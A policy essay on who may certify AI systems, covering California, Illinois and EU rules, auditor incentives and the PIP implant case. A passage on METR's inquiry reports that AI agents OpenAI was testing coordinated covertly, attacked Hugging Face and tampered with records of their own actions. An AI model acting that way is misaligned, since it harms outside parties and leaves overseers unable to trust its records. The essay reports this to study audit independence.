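California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a category of approved assessor called an independent verification organization (IVO). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and develop procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. The law sets no date for the first designation. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text.

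An applicant has to submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. In developing its criteria, the agency must consider at least whether an IVO:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable measurements
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- manages conflicts of interest
- is independent of the company it assesses

An IVO may charge that company market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

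Grounds for removal include misleading statements in an application or audit report, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding change that affects its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security information from these reports.

SB 813 leaves out two parts of Hadfield and Clark's design. It sets no outcomes that AI systems must meet, and it does not require any developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). If two IVOs assessed the same system by different methods and disagreed, the state would have no target of its own for judging which was too lenient.

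An earlier version of the bill would have set outcomes to some extent. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill as amended in June would have created a seven-member commission to publish two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for systems that substantially exceeded it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to oversee standards for fields as different as healthcare and transport. Amendments on 24 August removed both the commission and the standards.

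No one has to use an IVO, so the problem that the Toronto working group identified in 2024 remains. It found too little demand for AI certification to make certifiers invest. California had considered creating demand several times. Earlier versions of its 2025 laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) and companion chatbots required independent audits, but the requirements were removed before the bills passed. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the bill that created California's auditor register, four business associations described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent", without common procedures or rules of professional conduct. The committee's analysis suggests that this absence was the main obstacle, more than any lack of interest in audits. California has now begun to build the profession.

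SB 813 and AB 1405 set rules for auditors but no standard that AI systems must meet to pass an audit. The governor's office described the laws as the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI, according to a news report by Ramos, although Illinois had made some audits compulsory two months earlier.

### Protection from lawsuits

The 2025 version of SB 813 would have encouraged developers to volunteer for certification by giving them some protection in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage if a designated private body had certified their system.

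Suppose AI software steers a warehouse robot into a worker, and she sues the developer for negligence. She normally has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If the developer is certified, a law can require the court to presume that it took reasonable care unless she shows otherwise. Since she already has to prove negligence, this presumption matters most when her evidence is weak, as it may be if the developer holds the records. A law can go further and make the certificate a defence, so that the developer wins even if she proves it was careless.

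Supporters of such protection argue that certification costs money and companies need something in return. A small developer would also benefit from knowing in advance what a court will accept as reasonable care. Without such benefits, a voluntary scheme may attract only companies that were already careful.

But the injured worker would then bear the losses from the assessor's mistakes. The protection would also make lenient assessors more attractive, because their certificates would be just as useful in court as those from strict assessors. And lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents, so discouraging lawsuits could hide problems that the assessor missed. Legal protection would be easier to justify if the state set clear targets and regularly checked the assessors' work.

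The final law is much weaker. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer can show the jury the audit, but the worker can argue that it was poor or did not cover the robot's steering. The quoted wording began as a committee amendment in July 2026. The law also provides that failing to follow a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

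### The software industry's objections

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the accounting firm EY, welcomed the August amendments but still opposed the bill. It said that designating assessors was premature because California had not decided which uses of AI need outside verification or what an audit should examine. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the June version, argued that as AI systems grow more capable, it becomes harder to defend having no baseline for who can credibly test them.

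Designating assessors first is an easy way to start, provided that the legislature later decides who must use them. Deciding which systems need an audit would logically come first, but other business groups had objected to compulsory audits partly because no qualified profession existed to carry them out. If compulsory audits and a qualified profession each have to wait for the other, neither will come about.

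The Business Software Alliance is more persuasive on competence. SB 813 does not require an IVO to have a minimum amount of experience, hold accreditation, or show that anyone has independently validated its methods. Supporters have answered similar criticism by saying that detailed technical rules in a statute soon go out of date. An accreditation requirement would avoid that problem, because accreditation standards can change without a new statute. The agency could still add accreditation to the criteria, and probably should.

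The Alliance also worried that California's criteria would diverge from international standards. The law requires the agency to align with existing standards "to the extent practicable", which leaves it some room to differ. TechNet, another trade association, pointed out that other states were developing their own frameworks, so a developer operating nationwide could face several conflicting definitions of good practice.

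The clause on lawsuits poses another difficulty. It refers to a standard "identified under this chapter", but the law doesn't specify who identifies the standards or how a court can tell which one applies. The Alliance feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits in case someone sued them. It asked the legislature to add that declining an audit cannot by itself be used to prove negligence. The final text states that no developer has to hire an IVO but omits this addition.

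The Alliance suggested instead that companies run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own high-risk systems. This work is useful, but it is first-party assessment, so outsiders would still have to trust the company's account.

### California's register of auditors

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the companion law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that measures how well a chatbot answers medical questions, and makes no finding about compliance, would probably not need to register.

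Registration mainly requires disclosure. An auditor gives its name, the California laws it audits under, any accreditations, its procedures, and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It does not take an examination. Like SB 813, the law requires the state to publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

Registered auditors have continuing duties. Their staff must have the skills the audit requires and must follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist. The audit report must describe its limitations, including anything in its scope that the auditor did not examine and any important gaps in access. This should help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company.

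The independence rules bar auditors from assessing their own work, such as a control system they designed for the client. Anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months can't work on the audit, and auditors may not seek or accept a job there while working on it. An earlier version would have extended the job ban for 12 months after the audit. The final version dropped that extension, so an auditor could apply for a job at the client immediately after giving it a favourable report.

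Any member of the public can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not prevent employees from doing so or punish them for it. The agency may investigate but does not have to. It can refer a violation to the state's Attorney General or remove the auditor from the register, after giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem. A person harmed by an AI system could use this route to complain about a careless audit, but not to get compensation for the harm.

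Licensed accountants stay largely under their own profession's rules. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

The agency has until 1 January 2029 to open the register, and the ban on unregistered audits begins the same day. If the register opens only at the deadline, auditors will have no time to register before the ban applies. However, the law protects audits required by other statutes that took effect earlier. The agency estimated that running the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

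### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois's SB 315 was the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

The duty applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold by 2027 and more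 than 200 by 2030.

From 1 January 2028, such a developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The annual audits begin on the same date or 90 days after a developer first crosses the thresholds, whichever is later.

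The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. As with a management-system certificate, much depends on what the developer wrote in that framework. If it accepts a high level of risk, the auditor can truthfully report that the developer followed it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It does not expressly mention testing the models or interviewing staff. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are understandable for documents that could help someone steal a model, but they also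 make it harder for the auditor to compare documents or to defend its conclusions later.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect such things as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The law does exempt any unredacted report that officials hold from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one.

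The emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement, but only the Attorney General can sue a developer that skips the audit or fails to follow its framework. The civil penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

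Illinois does not license the auditors. They must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on its findings. But the developer decides which auditor meets these conditions, and the law has no procedure for barring an auditor that does poor work.

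Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects few candidates to qualify at first. Financial auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The firm advises developers to start looking for an auditor early. The first few auditors will have considerable influence over what counts as an adequate audit, because the Illinois law refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

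### Virginia, Connecticut and Ohio

Virginia has not licensed any assessors. As introduced, its Senate bill would have let the Virginia Information Technologies Agency license IVOs with help from an advisory board, according to a summary from VPAP (2026), a Virginia political data site. The enacted version (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026) only orders a study. A legislative commission on technology had to examine whether such a framework was feasible, what it would cost and whether risk could be measured. If the commission favoured the idea, it also had to consider licensing and which agency could manage it. The report was due by 1 November 2026.

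Fathom (2026), an advocacy group that promotes IVOs and sponsored SB 813 in California, called the Virginia act "landmark" legislation and reported votes of 84–14 and 40–0. Those votes were for a study, and some of the same legislators might vote against a licensing system. Kutner (2026), in *Delegate*, reported in October that Cliff Hayes, who introduced the House bill, expected Virginia to regulate AI in 2027. One legislator's forecast does not mean that the state has decided to license IVOs.

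TechNet's letter on SB 813 also mentions a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5 and a proposal for IVOs in Ohio's HB 628. Connecticut's programme is a pilot, so the state should not be counted as requiring developers to use licensed assessors.

### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year.

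The IVO would assess whether a developer's framework was adequate, as well as whether the developer complied with the law. This would address the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which a company can pass by following a poor plan. IVOs would have access to unredacted materials, staff and records. They would send their results to the Center, which could refer cases to the US Attorney General and would publish only combined findings.

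Anthropic published its own proposal the same month. Under it, the evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report, including a judgment on whether the redactions were justified. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer publishes the auditor's report after redacting it.

The Obernolte–Trahan text was still a discussion draft in late July, and its sponsors were collecting comments before introducing a bill. Members of the House have introduced a separate proposal, the FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925. Crowell & Moring thought in July that Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation soon. If it does, Illinois can let developers follow the federal rules instead of its own, provided the federal rules include independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

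### How the EU chooses notified bodies

Article 31 of the EU's AI Act sets out the criteria for notified bodies. A notified body must be a legal entity established in a member state, with suitable procedures, cybersecurity and confidentiality rules. It must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. It also needs permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant kinds of AI. It can subcontract some of the work, but must have enough expertise of its own to judge the subcontractors' work.

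The independence rules go further than the American ones. A notified body must be independent of the provider it assesses, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its senior managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and may not offer consultancy that might compromise their judgement. In California, a firm could advise a developer on one product and audit another if the relationship would not reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

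A national authority decides whether an applicant meets the criteria, usually with the help of an accreditation certificate. It can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The table compares this with the American measures.

| | Must developers use an assessor? | Who approves the assessor? | Who can remove the assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for some high-risk systems | A national authority | The same authority |
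| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | A state agency designates IVOs and registers auditors | The same agency |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, if they are large frontier developers | Nobody; the developer chooses | Nobody |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, if they are large frontier developers | A federal centre | The same centre |

The strict European rules exclude many of the people who know most about high-risk AI, because a notified body cannot use assessors who currently work for companies that build it or advise those that do. California's 12-month restriction would let it draw on a larger pool while the field is small, but with a greater risk that auditors will go easy on former colleagues or future employers. California's agency can still tighten the restriction without new legislation, because AB 1405 allows it to adopt additional standards of independence. Restoring the ban on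 auditors joining a client within a year of auditing it would be a good step.

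## Who pays the assessor, and what that does to the findings

Most assessors earn their income from the companies they assess, so, like the private regulators in a regulatory market, they are tempted to be lenient. The strength of that temptation depends on how much business is at stake and how likely anyone is to notice a false pass.

### When a false pass pays

The calculation for private regulators can be extended to any assessor. Let F be the future profit an assessor would lose by honestly failing a client, d the chance that someone detects a false pass, and L what the assessor loses if that happens. A false pass is profitable when:

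F > d × L

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A laboratory makes a profit of $40,000 a year from the company that sells hiring software, and expects five more years of work. Failing the software would raise the chance that the company leaves by 50 percentage points, so the laboratory's expected loss of profit from failing it, F, is 0.5 × 5 × $40,000 = $100,000. If an authority detected a false pass, the laboratory would lose its licence and other business worth $2 million. A false pass is therefore profitable on average if the chance of detection is below $100,000 / $2 million = 5%.

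| Policy | Term it changes | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| An authority chooses the assessor | F | Falls to about zero |
| The client can't switch assessors for three years | F | Falls to $40,000, so a 2% chance of detection is enough to deter |
| Another laboratory repeats 20% of assessments and would expose half of the false passes it rechecks | d | Rises to at least 10%, an expected loss of $200,000 |
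| Fines or lawsuits double the loss | L | Rises to $4 million, so a 2.5% chance is enough |
| The fee can't depend on the result | None | No change |

The last row describes SB 813's rule for IVOs, which may otherwise charge market rates. Under the companion law on auditors, in CalMatters' text, reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. These rules stop a developer from making payment depend on a favourable report, but the developer can still hire a different assessor the next year.

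An assessor with few clients is more tempted to pass a system that should fail. Suppose an assessor has n equally valuable clients, is certain to lose any client it fails, and would lose all of them if someone detected a false pass. A false pass is then profitable whenever the chance of detection is below 1/n. A 1% chance is enough to deter an assessor with 100 clients, but deterring one with four clients takes a 25% chance. An assessor that specialises in frontier AI could easily have only about four clients, because so few companies build frontier models.

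### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment on industrial pollution in India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state where highly polluting plants had needed a yearly outside audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

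The system already had several of the usual safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, while properly visiting a typical textile plant three times and analysing the samples cost around $800. Auditors therefore probably often invented readings.

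The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions, and ran for two years. The researchers randomly put about half of the plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
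- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

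Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant. The engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

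Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported violations more often where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore probably did not come from attracting more honest firms. Under the old system, the same firms found it profitable to report what their clients wanted.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. A change of that size in biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit is 30. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their highest readings are capped. The researchers had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

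Pollution fell mainly because the dirtiest plants released less water pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's behaviour probably explains this. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. An accurate AI audit would also change little if no authority acted on it.

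The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't establish how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no randomly chosen group went without it. The parts probably depend on each other. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent them. And if plants still chose their auditors, auditors could benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some checks.

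The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They measured only two years, and auditors might later have begun colluding with the people who checked them. The new rules also did not reach plants that avoided the audit. In both groups, roughly 30% of plants submitted no report in a given year.

### Car testers in New York

In Gujarat, plants could choose their auditors on price as well as leniency. In New York State, the government fixes the price of vehicle emissions tests. Licensed private garages do the testing, and most of them also repair cars. A garage that passes a car with excessive emissions may win a customer who spends far more on repairs and servicing than on the test.

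*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Each additional competitor increased leniency, up to the sixth. New facilities were the most likely to become more lenient when they faced competition, while those whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less.

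This study is observational, so areas with many garages could differ from other areas in some way that affects the results. Bennett and colleagues found that differences between the cars were very unlikely to explain the pattern. Competition also had a significantly larger effect on cars whose tests were easiest to manipulate. For cars built before 1996, a mechanic could make a temporary adjustment or test a different car in its place. Newer cars have a computer that records faults, which makes cheating harder.

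Competition may make AI assessment cheaper and faster, as governments often hope. But if licensing more assessors works as it did in New York, the newest ones will be under the most pressure to be lenient. The AI equivalent of repairs is consultancy. An assessor that hopes to sell a developer advice on its safety procedures risks losing that work, as well as the audit fee, if it fails the developer's model.

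### Factory auditors and credit ratings

Clothing and electronics brands use outside auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, and either the brand or the supplier pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 such audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. They also reported fewer when the same person had audited the factory before. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the others, so payment may not explain the whole gap.

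The problem extends beyond small garages and cheap pollution audits to credit ratings, which resemble AI assessments more closely than chimney readings do because the rater has to judge a complicated risk. Duflo and colleagues cite a study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies probably had more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

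### How far this applies to AI

The same incentive should apply to AI certification, since a developer that chooses its assessor has the same power as a textile plant that chose its auditor, but the remedy that worked in Gujarat is harder to transfer.

Random assignment requires several qualified assessors. In the Gujarat study, 42 audit firms were working in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. But few firms are likely to qualify for the first frontier AI audits in Illinois. An assessor also needs months to learn how a large developer works, so a new draw every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know the client takes a lot of work.

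Repeat checks are in one way easier for AI than for factories, because a developer can save the exact version of a model that the assessor tested, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But two honest laboratories can still disagree, as the Singaporean and Korean institutes did, so a bonus for matching the second laboratory's results would partly reward luck.

Who pays the assessor matters less when the finding is a simple measurement. If an assessor reports that hiring software shortlists women at 82% of the rate for men, another assessor can run the same version on the same applications and should get almost the same figure. An opinion that a developer's plan for preventing catastrophes is adequate gives no such figure to compare, but a second assessor could still check whether the first one read the records and ran the tests it described. California's registered auditors will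 have to keep the documents behind their findings for at least ten years, which would make such checks possible.

### Can reputation keep assessors honest?

Assessors often reply that their business depends on trust. If buyers learn that a laboratory passes bad systems, its certificates become worthless and developers stop paying for them. In the model, reputation increases L and could even reverse the sign of F, because a developer that wants to impress buyers may prefer a strict assessor. In related work, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even under Gujarat's old system.

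For reputation to work as a check on assessors, mistakes have to come to light and people have to trace them to the assessor. Buyers must also know which assessor issued a certificate and care about the difference. A hospital choosing software to read chest scans might well pay more for a certificate from a laboratory it trusts. But a New York driver only needs the car to pass inspection, and a pass from any licensed garage is equally valid. A developer that wants an audit only because the law requires one is in much the same position. Reputation is therefore likely to work better for voluntary certificates than for compulsory ones.

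Concern for reputation is a weaker check on assessors when disasters are rare, since a careless assessor may have a clean record for many years. The person making the decision may also have different interests from the firm. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one, but the partner who manages that client's account may not be able to. Arthur Andersen had a valuable reputation to protect when it audited the energy company Enron, and it collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. According to Duflo and colleagues, recent American history suggests that even markets with only a few large, well-known firms need outside oversight to keep reports reliable.

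### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

An assessor can depend on a developer without charging it a fee. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed an investigation by outside researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

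METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of its work with OpenAI. METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth in six days on the company's premises. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the agreed questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR was free to describe the general terms and to state whether important information was missing.

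METR could not spend the credits on salaries, but they paid for AI agents to read some 1,300 transcripts. Many of these were millions of words or word fragments long, and three people could not have read them all in the time. The developer under investigation therefore supplied the main tool for investigating it. That tool, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models METR identified in the attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) pointed out both facts while SB 813 awaited the governor's signature. METR noticed no deliberate deception by the model, but acknowledged that it could not rule this out and that the model's summaries were sometimes too charitable to the agents in the transcripts.

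Access probably mattered more than the credits. METR writes that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It admits that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. In the model, F was the risk of not being invited back rather than a lost fee.

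The report included damaging findings, among them that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that some had tampered with the records of their own actions. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data. METR was also open about the terms, so readers can judge the report for themselves more easily than they can with most assessors' reports. Still, OpenAI set the limits on what the public knows about the attack.

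OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls METR's work a "third-party assessment", which by ISO and IEC's definition must be free of the developer's control. METR controlled its conclusions but not the scope. SB 813 might permit a similar arrangement, because it requires an independent verification organization (IVO) to reach its conclusions free of the developer's control but does not mention who sets the questions.

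Assessors can reduce their dependence on developers by having other work. Buck wrote on the forum LessWrong that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome for Redwood but would not threaten its existence. The same loss would endanger an organisation whose main activity is testing unreleased models.

### Other ways to pay

The company being assessed usually pays the assessor. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly. The main alternatives differ in both who chooses the assessor and who pays.

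| Design | Effect on the assessor's incentive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The client pays and chooses | The assessor loses future work if it is strict | Leniency can win business |
| A levy on developers pays, and a public fund chooses | A developer can't punish a strict assessor | Large developers may try to influence the fund |
| The state pays and chooses | The same as with a levy | The work depends on public budgets and political support |
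| An insurer pays and chooses | The assessor works for someone who loses money if a bad system passes | The insurer cares only about harms it may have to pay for |
| An authority allocates assessors at random, whoever pays | Leniency brings no extra clients | It needs several qualified assessors |

Who chooses the assessor matters more than who pays. A developer can pay the bill without gaining much influence if an authority picks the assessor and fixes the fee. But if the developer chooses, a lenient assessor will still get more work, even when a central fund pays. The Gujarat experiment changed both who chose the assessor and who paid. Its pool contained money raised for the study, so it did not test whether an industry would accept a levy.

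Some American states test cars at their own facilities, which is a precedent for the state paying for AI assessments. State payment removes the assessor's need to please customers, but a government that wants a successful AI industry, or is itself buying the system, may also prefer a favourable result.

Insurers have the most direct financial interest in accurate assessments. If a warehouse robot's software injures workers, the insurer pays the claims, so it wants to know beforehand whether the software is safe. This incentive is weaker for hiring software, because rejected applicants rarely discover bias and sue. It is also weak for catastrophes, where the damage could exceed both the policy limit and the insurer's assets. An insurer that demands a much stricter assessment than its rivals may also lose customers.

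For compulsory audits of frontier developers, the best option looks like funding the audits through a levy and having a public authority assign the assessors. The authority could assign an assessor for about three years, long enough to learn how the company works, and have a different assessor repeat part of the work each year. With only three or four qualified assessors, the assignment would not be very random, but the developer still could not dismiss an assessor for an unwelcome finding. The fee would have to cover a thorough audit and the computing it requires, so that the assessor would not need free credits from the company it was examining.

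California could not finance this with fees from its auditor register, because those fees may not exceed the cost of running it. Illinois would be a better place to start, since its largest developers must already pay for an annual audit, but its legislature would need to stop those developers from choosing their own auditors.

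## Medical devices and aircraft: delegated certification that failed

TÜV Rheinland, a German assessor, certified breast implants for their manufacturer, and the implants turned out to contain industrial silicone. Boeing employees certified parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US government, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Both assessors depended on the manufacturer for their income, but they failed in quite different ways. TÜV Rheinland did not look closely enough to find out what was in the implants, while some of the Boeing employees knew about the danger and did not tell the regulator.

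### Implants filled with the wrong gel

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French maker of silicone breast implants. Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, it needed a notified body to approve its quality system. It chose TÜV Rheinland, which approved the system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design, which specified a gel from the American supplier NuSil. It certified the design in March 2004.

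By then PIP had been using a different gel for over a year. It began doing so in October 2002, the month of TÜV Rheinland's first renewal, according to the criminal investigation described in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

The French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the regulations. PIP usually knew when the auditors were coming. Its employees hid the unapproved gel once they heard of an audit, and the company deleted records of the gel from its purchasing database.

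However, PIP did not falsify the entries for the approved gel, which showed that purchases from NuSil fell sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of these implants. The auditors had checked the purchasing department, and some told investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of such an audit. The auditors could have compared the gel purchased with the implants produced, or asked NuSil how much it had delivered.

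The French health products regulator discovered the substitution when it inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and a court eventually convicted its managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

An estimated 30,000 women in France and 300,000 worldwide had the implants. The French authorities recorded more than 7,500 ruptures and 3,000 adverse effects, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. They advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, and more than 18,000 women in France did.

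### What the notified body had to check

TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's implant design, which specified NuSil gel, and its quality system, which described how PIP was supposed to buy and check that gel. Neither approval could establish what was in the implants that left the factory. The directive allowed a notified body to visit without warning and test products, but the question was whether it required this.

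The question reached the EU's Court of Justice through the case of Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that an inspection of delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that the purpose of a notified body's work is to protect patients, but it left national law to determine when a patient can claim damages.

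Under this rule, an assessor that examines very little will find little evidence that would oblige it to examine more. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because it saw no sign that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence.

TÜV Rheinland argued in France that comparing gel with implants was complicated, since PIP bought many raw materials, made several kinds of implant and kept stocks. It also argued that the reported rupture rate was about 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, in line with other manufacturers, and rose only at the end of 2009. If those figures are right, patients' reports would not have revealed the fraud for years. The argument about complexity is weaker, because stocks could explain a small gel order but hardly a year with no orders.

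### Thirteen years to settle liability

French and German courts disagreed from the start about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held that it was and awarded 1,700 women a provisional €3,000 each. Every German court that had heard a PIP case by the time of the referral to Luxembourg had rejected liability, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

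An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned the Toulon judgment in 2015. The Cour de cassation quashed that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the appeal court found TÜV Rheinland partly liable (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). The company's lawyer said the ruling contradicted both the Schmitt judgment and a decision the Versailles appeal court had made four months earlier.

On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, care and vigilance. The missing gel purchases were the kind of evidence the Schmitt judgment described, so the auditors should have made an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud.

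A second judgment from the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), also dealt with TÜV Rheinland's French sister company, whose auditors did much of the work as subcontractors. The auditors had noted large and recurring departures from the approved quality system in sterilisation and complaint handling. But they played down these problems, recommended keeping the certificate and grew steadily closer to PIP. Factory auditors who return to the same site similarly tend to report fewer violations.

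The second judgment also lets women claim for the anxiety of living with the implants. It covers women and distributors outside the EU, because they too relied on the CE marking.

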